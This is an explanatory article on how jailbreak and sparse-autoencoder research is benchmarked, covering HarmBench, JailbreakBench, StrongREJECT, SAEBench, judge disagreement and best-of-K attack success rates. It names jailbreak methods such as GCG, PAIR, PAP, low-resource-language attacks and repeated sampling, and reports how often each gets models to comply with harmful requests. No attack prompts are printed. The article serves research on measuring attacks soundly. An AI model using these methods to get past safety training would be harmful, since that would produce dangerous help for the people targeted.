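# Standardized Evaluation Suites in AI Safety Research: Making Jailbreak and Sparse Autoencoder Papers Comparable

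## Two research literatures whose results could not be compared

An evaluation suite is a published package of test items, running conditions and scoring rules that different papers can use unchanged. Its harness is the software that runs it. The best-known suites in AI safety research date from 2024 and 2025 and are used to study jailbreaks and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Jailbreaks are inputs meant to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. SAEs are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few active directions, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning.

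The two areas have little in common technically, but researchers in both published many papers before they had a common test. Each team chose its own way of measuring success, so a reader who had read all the papers could not tell which jailbreak was the strongest or which SAE was the best.

### What a jailbreak paper measures

Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a phishing email. A jailbreak paper proposes an attack on that training and reports how often the attack works. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start from a list of harmful requests, use the attack to modify each one, and send the modified inputs to the target model, the model they are testing. A judge, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model, then decides which responses count as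 successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge finds a success.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the attacker's task in one line. Given a harmful goal $G$, find an input $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the target model's response. The judge is part of the definition. Change the judge and a different set of inputs counts as jailbreaks.

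In a hypothetical case, a team collects 50 harmful requests, all of which the target model refuses when they are sent unmodified. The team then applies its attack and judges the responses with a program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The program finds none in 40 of the 50 responses, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%. A second team, using 100 requests of its own and a language model as judge, reports 60% for a different attack. The first attack's higher score may not mean that it is better, because its requests may have been easier and some of the 40 responses may have been rambling text that neither refused nor helped. If 15 of them were, a stricter judge would have counted 25 successes out of 50, and the first attack would have scored lower than the second.

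Real gaps can be much wider than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests. One family of attacks, which uses low-resource languages, had an average ASR of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. It ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the second. For one of the models, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that a scoring model had picked out and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

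### Ten papers and nine setups

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten earlier jailbreak papers and found nine distinct evaluation setups. Seven of the papers are known by the names of their attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, PAP, Persona and GPTFuzzer), and the other three are by Perez, Liu and Shen, each with colleagues. AdvBench, which recurs below, is a set of 520 harmful requests introduced with GCG in 2023.

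| Setup | Requests | Judge | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One broad behaviour (offensive text) and three other tasks | Trained classifier and rules | Perez |
| B | AdvBench | Search for refusal phrases | GCG, AutoDAN |
| C | 43 categories of harm | GPT-4 | Persona |
| D | 40 requests | Human readers | Liu |
| E | 50 requests from AdvBench | GPT-4, shown the original request | PAIR, TAP |
| F | 42 requests | GPT-4, not shown the original request | PAP |
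| G | AdvBench | A GPT model, not shown the original request | AutoDAN |
| H | 100 requests | Trained classifier | GPTFuzzer |
| I | 390 requests | ChatGLM, a chat model | Shen |

Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten papers, only two, GCG with AutoDAN and PAIR with TAP, share a setup. Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) within any of the other 43 pairs means comparing numbers from different tests.

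Papers can partly make up for this by running older attacks again as baselines. Six of the ten included GCG, but none compared more than five attacks, and three tested only one. The ten papers cover 18 attacks, and by a count from the same survey, only 27 of the 153 possible pairs were tested in the same paper. Even results for the same attack may not be comparable across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which researchers cut off the target model's response could change the ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching, and earlier papers had no standard length.

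A larger survey, *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also found no consensus on which kind of judge to use. It reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and sorted their judges into four kinds: human annotators, phrase matching, chat models given instructions, and text classifiers. Papers that used the same kind of judge could still differ, since each team that searched for refusal phrases wrote its own list. The data sets that researchers use to check judges differ as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) relies on two collections of human labels. It reports that one has three grades of success and includes refusals, while the other has two grades and leaves refusals out.

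Readers often could not repeat a jailbreak measurement. Chao and colleagues complain that many teams withheld their attack inputs or their code, or tested commercial models that the provider kept changing. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack success rate (ASR) of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They think exaggerated success rates may well be more common than accurate ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, go further and say that many of the ASRs researchers compare are not comparable, even within a single study.

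### What a sparse autoencoder paper measures

While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is an attempt to re-express the list in terms that do. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

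$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, a direction that the SAE has learned, and says how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

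The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of $h$ times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most entries to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

A toy example shows how the two parts of the loss conflict. Let the activation be $x = (3, 4.1)$, let $\lambda$ be 0.1, ignore the decoder's offset, and give the SAE three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. With the first two latents active at 3 and 4.1, the SAE reproduces $x$ exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. With only the third latent active, at strength 5, the reconstruction is $(3, 4)$. That leaves an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5, so the loss is 0.51. Training therefore favours the description with one latent, even though it is slightly less accurate. If the third latent were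 active only on French text, for example, a person could understand what it represents, but the loss does not measure whether latents are understandable.

Most SAE papers propose a change to this recipe. Karvonen and colleagues sort the proposals by what they alter. Gated and Switch SAEs change the network structure. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ProLU and Feature Choice SAEs replace the function that decides which latents are active. P-anneal, Matryoshka and Feature-Aligned SAEs change the loss. Most of the inventors of these ten alternatives argued for them by showing a lower reconstruction error at a given L0.

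Reconstruction error and L0 are close to what training already optimises, and anyone can compute them from activations alone, without labels. Ideally, researchers would compare the SAE's latents with the features the language model actually uses, but nobody has a list of those features. They arose in training, and researchers build SAEs to find them. In jailbreak research, people can at least read a response and judge whether it helps with the harmful request, and the three experts who labelled responses for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time, whereas no expert can look at an activation and identify its true features. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAE researchers rely instead on proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for a quality nobody can observe.

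Reconstruction at a given L0 is a proxy of this kind, and it can be badly misleading. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing. Similarly, adding a fourth latent to the toy example that points exactly along $(3, 4.1)$ lowers the loss a little further, to about 0.508, though the new latent merely memorises one input.

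The SAE papers were hard to compare for a somewhat different reason than the jailbreak papers. Many of them reported a common metric, but it didn't show which SAE was more useful. The tests that came closer to measuring usefulness, such as asking a language model to describe what a latent responds to, varied from paper to paper or failed to distinguish between the designs.

### The suites and their parts

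A suite fixes these choices once for everyone who uses it. A jailbreak suite has to fix the harmful requests, the judge, and the running conditions, such as how the target model generates its responses and how long they may be. An SAE suite has to fix the tasks, the metrics, and the language model and layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs. Many suites also include earlier results so that new ones can be compared with them.

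The main jailbreak suites appeared within a few months of each other. HarmBench came out in February 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours and a first comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models. StrongREJECT followed the same month with 313 requests and a judge that scores how useful a response would be to an attacker. JailbreakBench came out that spring with 100 requests, an archive of attack inputs and a public leaderboard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released a beta version of SAEBench in December 2024, admitting that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". They reported eight metrics for more than 200 SAEs and refused to merge them into a single score. The full paper appeared in 2025.

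### Two views of what a suite does

A convenient measure of a paper's value is what it lets an informed reader conclude that they could not conclude before. Suppose an eleventh team had joined the ten in the table above, testing a new attack in its own setup with GCG as the only baseline. Its readers would have learned one comparison, between the new attack and GCG in that setup. If the ten teams had each tested one attack in a shared setup, and the eleventh had used it too, the same work would have let readers compare the new attack with all ten.

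On one view, standard suites make results comparable again. Mazeika and colleagues argue that disparate evaluations were holding back progress on both attacks and defences, and Souly and colleagues trace inflated jailbreak success rates to the lack of a standard benchmark. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse than their rivals on the traditional measures but substantially better on tests of whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart. A paper that reported only the traditional measures would have given readers a reason to drop the design.

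The opposing view is that researchers overfit to a suite's few narrow metrics, making gains on its items, attacks or judge that do not carry over to fresh ones. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando warns that jailbreaks are turning into a new ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for years over a single accuracy figure. Rando also considers most jailbreak papers alike and no longer valuable to the community, a complaint that would stand even if all their numbers were comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that security research on language models now studies less clearly defined problems than it used to, which makes it riskier to let one metric stand for the whole problem. Chanin describes a corresponding danger for SAEs, where researchers build on whichever variant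 won the last comparison. Those small wins add up to real progress if the metrics rank SAEs reliably, but noisy metrics lead researchers to pursue changes that only look better and to miss real improvements.

The history of AdvBench gives this second view some support. AdvBench is an informal standard, but a flawed one. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers in *GuidedBench*, and their table shows that at least 23 drew on AdvBench and at least 16 searched for refusal phrases. They suspect that new teams keep the old configuration so that they can compare their results with earlier work. If so, a shared measure can stay in use after it stops being useful because it is shared. But the habit also shows that researchers want comparability enough to accept a poor measure, and they might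 be as loyal to a better one.

If suites restore the value of each paper, an attack that gains ten points on a suite should also do better on requests and judges its designers never saw, and an SAE that scores higher on the metrics should do better in practical use. If later papers are overfitting to the suite, those gains should shrink or vanish outside it.

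## Deciding whether two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may measure different things even if both attacks were tested with the same requests on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a test for whether comparing two ASRs is sound. They take it from statistics and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

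### What an attack success rate estimates

They start with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% of patients on the standard one. These percentages are facts about the patients in the trial. But a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, for whom the percentages are only estimates. The quantity that an estimate approximates is its estimand. If the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, the estimands would have differed, and the comparison would have been unfair however many patients took part.

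An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. To define its estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion $s$, which settles for any request and response whether the response really is the kind of behaviour the tester is looking for;
- a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, the wider population of harmful requests that the tested requests represent;
- a set of conditions $\mathcal{C}$, such as what the attacker knows, what the attacker can access and how much effort the attacker can spend.

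The estimand also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each request. With a single attempt, it is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{G \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(\text{LLM}(P_G), G) = 1\,\big],$$

where $P_G$ is the input that the attack produces for the goal $G$. In a real experiment, a judge stands in for $s$, and a list of perhaps 100 requests stands in for $\mathcal{D}$.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to measure, are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its estimand accurately (measurement validity). Measurement validity is not enough on its own. For example, a team could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such responses perfectly, but that ASR would provide no information about safety.

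A shared suite helps more with coherence than with validity. If all teams use the same requests, judge and number of attempts, their estimands should match. The ranking of attacks can still be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's, or if many of the requests are not really harmful. Some comparisons within a single suite are also incoherent. For example, papers often conclude that a model is more vulnerable in one area of harm than another, but rarely check that the requests in the two areas are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in the other.

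A comparison can be fair even when the procedures differ. For example, to compare how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French, researchers need one definition of toxic speech but a separate way of detecting it for each language.

### A rate of 0.89 against a rate of 0.31

The main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. Using the same judge for both attacks, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

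The two attacks had very different numbers of chances. GCG spent 500 optimisation steps on each request, after which the target model gave one response. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 and passed it to the judge. If $R_1, \dots, R_{392}$ are those responses and $J$ is the judge, the two estimands are roughly

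$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}} = \Pr[J(R) = 1], \qquad \alpha_{\text{GE}} = \Pr\Big[\max_{k \le 392} J(R_k) = 1\Big].$$

The second formula is slightly simplified because the judge does the picking. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the separate scoring model instead lowers the rate only modestly.

So 0.31 is a one-shot rate, while 0.89 is a best-of-392 rate, which counts a request as a success if any of the 392 responses succeeds. To see how much this matters, suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1 - p$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

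$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 on every request would therefore have a reported ASR of 98%. If all requests were equally difficult, a one-shot success rate of 0.56% would be enough to produce an ASR of 89%.

We still can't tell from the two published numbers which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 chances, by judging responses to 392 of the 500 inputs it produces during its search.

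### Why the average rate is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment to find out what the extra attempts had contributed. They used the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses to each under every generation setting, from both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. The settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

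On the larger model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. The paper concludes that the settings had little effect by themselves, and that the high ASR came from sampling random responses and counting an attack as successful if any response succeeded. The smaller model fits this explanation less well, since its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

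The best-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays the same because requests differ in difficulty. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If the 20 easy requests instead succeed 80% of the time and the 80 difficult ones 5% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar change at higher temperatures. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests had some chance of succeeding.

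As a result, a reader cannot turn a published one-shot rate into a best-of-$K$ rate by applying the formula. Even separate measurements for each request may not be enough. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, then applied the formula to each request's own success rate to predict the best-of-1,000 rate. Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, the predictions were too low by an average of 12 percentage points, and none was too high.

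The bias comes from requests that rarely succeed. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. Its measured rate is then zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, although it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues did much better by fitting a curve, a beta distribution, to the spread of success probabilities across requests. In their model, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the rate after $n$ attempts, then for a larger number $N$

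$$1 - \text{ASR}_N \approx (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ depends on the attack, the target model, the judge and the requests. With $a = 0.4$, for instance, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40% of the resisting requests still resisting. This method cut the average error from 12 points to 1.7. It could help put two papers on the same footing, but only if they publish the number of successes for each request.

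Because $a$ differs between attacks, changing only the number of attempts can change their ranking. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM beat simple text augmentation with one attempt but trailed it at 15. Comparing the two at a single value of $K$ therefore can't establish which is stronger.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux et al. (2025) recommend that researchers clearly separate single-trial attacks from many-trial ones. They also recommend fixing either the attack's budget or its success rate and comparing attacks on the other. The budget doesn't have to be a number of responses. One attack may use hours of computation on a single input, while another sends thousands of inputs that each take little computation, and a company can more easily notice the second.

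### Asking again as a baseline

If repeated attempts alone can raise a rate so much, a best-of-$K$ attack should at least beat the plain request sent $K$ times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on requests from an earlier survey, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which had run 17 attacks on eight models with 160 requests. The survey allowed most of the attacks that search for an input up to 50 modifications per request, but sent each plain request only once. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the strongest attack, LAA, and 0.72 for the runner-up, Generation Exploitation.

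Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 and got an attack success rate of 0.83. Taken at face value, this means that 16 of the 17 attacks were less effective than repeating the plain request.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable because they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. That expectation may be optimistic. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4, with instructions to reject responses that only restated the question or failed to answer it, and its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of 640 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier released with Generation Exploitation, on responses from a very random setting. Nguyen and colleagues later used that classifier in a similar experiment with different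 requests, and it counted 80% of plain requests as successes, while a judge with a detailed rubric counted 50%. The baseline's true success rate could well be lower than 0.83.

The baseline is also too demanding for some of the attacks. Several of the 17 apply a fixed template or encoding and probably had only one attempt at each request, so comparing them with a best-of-50 baseline is as unfair as comparing GCG with Generation Exploitation, which had 392 attempts.

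Even so, the result would hold after a large correction. If the baseline's true ASR were 0.60, only two of the 17 attacks would beat it. Readers of a paper that reports a best-of-$K$ rate without this baseline cannot tell how much of the rate comes from the attack.

### Eight attacks under three judges

The study by Nguyen and colleagues varies the judge, the number of attempts and whether an attack is used at all. It tests Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B on 50 AdvBench requests with no near-duplicates. Its judges are the two already described (keyword matching for refusal phrases, and Qwen3-30B scoring each response with the StrongREJECT rubric) and the classifier from the Generation Exploitation paper.

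The table gives the success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model. It also shows how many responses each attack could draw from the target model for one request.

| Attack | Responses per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
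| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Like the low-resource language attack, PAP changes rank depending on the judge. It ranks seventh under keyword matching and first under the rubric. Strictness alone can't explain the differences between judges, because the classifier gives the language attack a far higher success rate than the rubric does but gives DeepInception, which has the second-highest rate under the rubric, a rate of zero.

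Disagreement between two judges doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. They may apply different success criteria, so that their ASRs estimate different quantities, which is a problem of coherence. They may also be meant to measure the same criterion but make different mistakes, which is a problem of validity. Keyword matching clearly has a validity problem if success means getting useful help.

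Even with a perfect judge, none of the three columns would rank the attacks fairly, because the number of responses each attack could use ranged from 1 to 25. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this difference for two of the attacks on Vicuna, using the rubric. Under the original settings, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, which limited it to at most five responses too. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

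DeepInception's rise is consistent with the best-of-$K$ formula. If every request had a 32% chance of success, five attempts would have raised the rate to about 85%, and a smaller increase is expected when some requests are much harder than others. Rewriting's fall is harder to interpret. Running one search instead of five reduced both the number of responses and the number of starting points, and Nguyen and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. Even with equal numbers of responses, the attacks did not use equal compute, because rewriting also calls a model to rephrase its inputs.

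Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant. Small samples are a problem in this research. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. With 25 successes on 50 requests, the interval is roughly 36% to 64%. The two gaps between rewriting and DeepInception are each more than three times the standard error expected with 50 requests, so an unlucky choice of requests probably doesn't explain them. But Nguyen and colleagues ran the complete experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would change in a second run.

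In their last experiment, the researchers used no attack. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. After one attempt at each request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. After 100 attempts, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated an ASR of 42%, but did so informally, without written criteria.

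This supports including a repeated-sampling baseline at an ordinary temperature. It also shows that a model can refuse a request once and still comply later. The gap between 100% and 42% suggests that many of the apparent successes were judging errors. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, 50 failed attempts per request will produce at least one false success for 39.5% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that one attack using very many samples had the highest ASR of those tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives.

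Nguyen and colleagues' rubric rates have weaknesses too. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B as a judge against independent human labels in this setting. The same model also wrote inputs for PAP and guided PAIR's search, so it was partly judging its own work, which may have helped PAP rank first. The study covers only three small models, so its ranking of the attacks may not hold for larger ones. It provides much stronger evidence that rankings depend on the procedure than it does for any particular ranking.

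### Other choices that change the rate

Two papers with the same judge and the same $K$ can still define success differently. A team with ten templates for its attack can report either the success rate of the best single template or the share of requests on which at least one template works. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both. Some teams also tune an attack on the same requests they test it on, while others tune it on separate ones.

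Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how far such definitions can diverge. They ran PAIR on Mistral-7B in nine configurations. The best configuration had an ASR of 69%, the average was 39.7%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of requests. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Maple and colleagues attribute the difference between 69% and 88% to configurations succeeding on different requests. However, trying several configurations also means making several attempts, and repeating the best one might have closed part of the gap.

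Small technical differences can also change an ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the code and the model's chat format, and the attack's ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. If a new attack beat GCG by ten percentage points, such differences might explain the whole lead.

Baselines rebuilt by a rival team deserve particular caution, because a hurried rebuild of an older attack can easily make the team's own attack look better. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an effort to turn published attacks into working code. On six attacks with especially large shortfalls, the rebuilt versions averaged 16.2 points below the published ASRs, and a more careful second pass reduced the shortfall to 7.6 points. The researchers attributed most of the shortfall to implementation errors, such as small mismatches in how an attack retries after a failure.

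### Reading a published rate

Red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) is sometimes done only to show that a failure exists. That doesn't require a comparable rate. One harmful response, confirmed by a competent reader, proves that a model can produce it, regardless of the number of attempts, the choice of requests or the lack of a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. Problems arise when someone turns a collection of such failures into a percentage and ranks models or attacks by it.

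For a reader who does want to compare two ASRs, their conditions and the advice of Nguyen and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues suggest the following checks:

1. What counts as a success: the absence of a refusal, a breach of a stated policy, or useful help with the harmful request?
2. Does the percentage count responses or requests? If it counts requests, how many responses could each attack draw, and was one success enough?
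3. Did the researchers send the plain requests as many times as the attack was allowed to try, with the same generation settings?
4. Are the requests the same in both papers, and would complying with them really be harmful?
5. Did both papers test the same version of the target model, with the same system prompt, chat format and temperature?
6. Did the researchers choose the attack's settings after seeing results on the requests they report?
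7. Did the same judge score both attacks, and did anyone check its verdicts by hand on responses from each of them?
8. Did that judge, or the model behind it, also guide one of the attacks?
9. Is the difference larger than the uncertainty from the number of requests and from repeated runs?

Many papers don't give enough information to decide whether their attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the ASR were often ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation. Readers can seldom correct a comparison afterwards unless the researchers saved the outcome of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

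## Fixing the requests and running conditions of a jailbreak suite

Suite builders try to fix in advance the conditions that readers can seldom correct for afterwards. HarmBench and JailbreakBench differ greatly in their requests, their running conditions and what they require each user to publish.

### How HarmBench got its requests

Mazeika and colleagues first had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then wrote requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. Complying with a request had to break a law or a widely held norm, so that most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to comply.

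They then removed or reworded requests that people often make for innocent reasons. A request for encryption code, for instance, may come from a security engineer or from someone writing ransomware. Developers are unlikely to forbid it, so a model that complies isn't necessarily unsafe.

HarmBench also aimed for many requests where a model would help an attacker more than a search engine would. As a small check, one of its researchers spent 10 minutes searching Google for 20 random requests from each of three sets. The researcher found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, another early set, but to none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with background material that the model has to use.

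The finished set has 510 requests of four functional types:

- 200 standard requests, each a short self-contained text like those in AdvBench;
- 100 contextual requests, such as one that supplies a profile of a voter and asks for an email persuading her of a false claim about an election;
- 100 copyright requests, which ask for the text of protected books or lyrics;
- 110 multimodal requests, which refer to an image, such as a photograph of a lock to be picked.

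By subject, the requests fall into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

StrongREJECT (Souly et al.) takes nearly the opposite approach to suites that favor unsearchable requests. It includes only requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders can check the answers against known facts and researchers can publish them without giving anyone new dangerous knowledge. Both policies are reasonable, but suites built on them measure different things. A high score on easily found information shows that a model's refusals have failed, but it is weaker evidence that the failure would help a criminal.

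Mazeika and colleagues also divided their requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing. Teams may adjust an attack or a defence on the development requests, but not on the test requests or on any others with the same meaning. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an attack isn't really automated if a researcher has to tune it by hand for each request. But the test requests are public, so the rule depends on the teams' honesty.

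### How long a response may be

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the tester has to decide how many tokens to allow. This limit alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under phrase matching, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512 tokens for everyone.

Under phrase matching, raising the token limit can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input should always get the same response, and a higher limit only adds text to the end. Any apology in the first 150 tokens is therefore also in the first 512, but a response with no apology in its first 150 tokens may have one later, which would turn a success into a failure. A team could raise its ASR by cutting responses short.

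Chouldechova and colleagues object that this is a fault in the judge. Adding words to the end of a harmful response can hardly make it harmless, so if the measured rate falls, the judge must be making more mistakes on longer texts. Fixing the length gives every team the same conditions but leaves the mistakes in place. This is a fair criticism of phrase matching, but a suite would need a fixed length even with a perfect judge, because a low limit can cut off a response before the harmful part begins.

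Greedy decoding makes results easy to repeat, but it also has a drawback: each input gets only one response, while the chat services people use normally add some randomness. In HarmBench's first run, Llama 2 7B complied with only 0.8% of the plain text requests. In Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment, the same model eventually complied with about half of a different set of plain requests. The HarmBench score therefore greatly understates how vulnerable the model is to an attacker who repeats requests.

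HarmBench also settles how to count attacks that produce several inputs for one request. If an attack $g$ produces inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for a request $y$, its ASR on the target model $f$ is

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), y\big),$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the response cut off at $T$ tokens and $c$ is 1 if the classifier finds a success and 0 if not. The attack gets the average of its inputs, with no credit for the best one. This rule makes attacks with different numbers of inputs easier to compare, but it is hard on those that rely on variety. PAP, which tries five inputs per request, had the lowest average of all the text attacks in HarmBench, 16.6%, which was below even the average for plain requests. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, where one success in five was enough, it ranked first under the rubric. The models, judges and code also differed, so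 the counting rule probably explains only part of the change.

### What the first HarmBench run found

Of the 33 models in the first run, 24 had openly available weights, and one was a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Two of the 18 attack methods, plain requests and a collection of jailbreaks written by ordinary users, are baselines. Not every method can run on every model. GCG, for example, needs access to the target's weights.

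HarmBench found no attack that worked well on every model and no model that resisted every attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on all text requests for a few combinations of attack and model. TAP-Transfer reuses inputs that the TAP attack found against GPT-4.

| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP-Transfer | PAIR | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 0.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
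| Llama 2 70B | 37.5% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 66.0% | 59.8% | 53.5% | 24.3% |
| Starling 7B | 66.0% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% |

A paper that tested GCG and AutoDAN only on Starling would have found AutoDAN clearly stronger, while one that used only Llama 2 would have found AutoDAN nearly useless. Both papers could have been careful and correct, but they would still have misled readers about the attacks in general.

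Starling complied with 57% of the plain requests, so PAIR's 58.3% is barely an improvement. On the standard requests, another model, Zephyr 7B, complied with 83% when asked plainly and 70% when attacked with PAIR. Models that refuse so little are poor targets for comparing attacks, and including many of them raises every attack's average.

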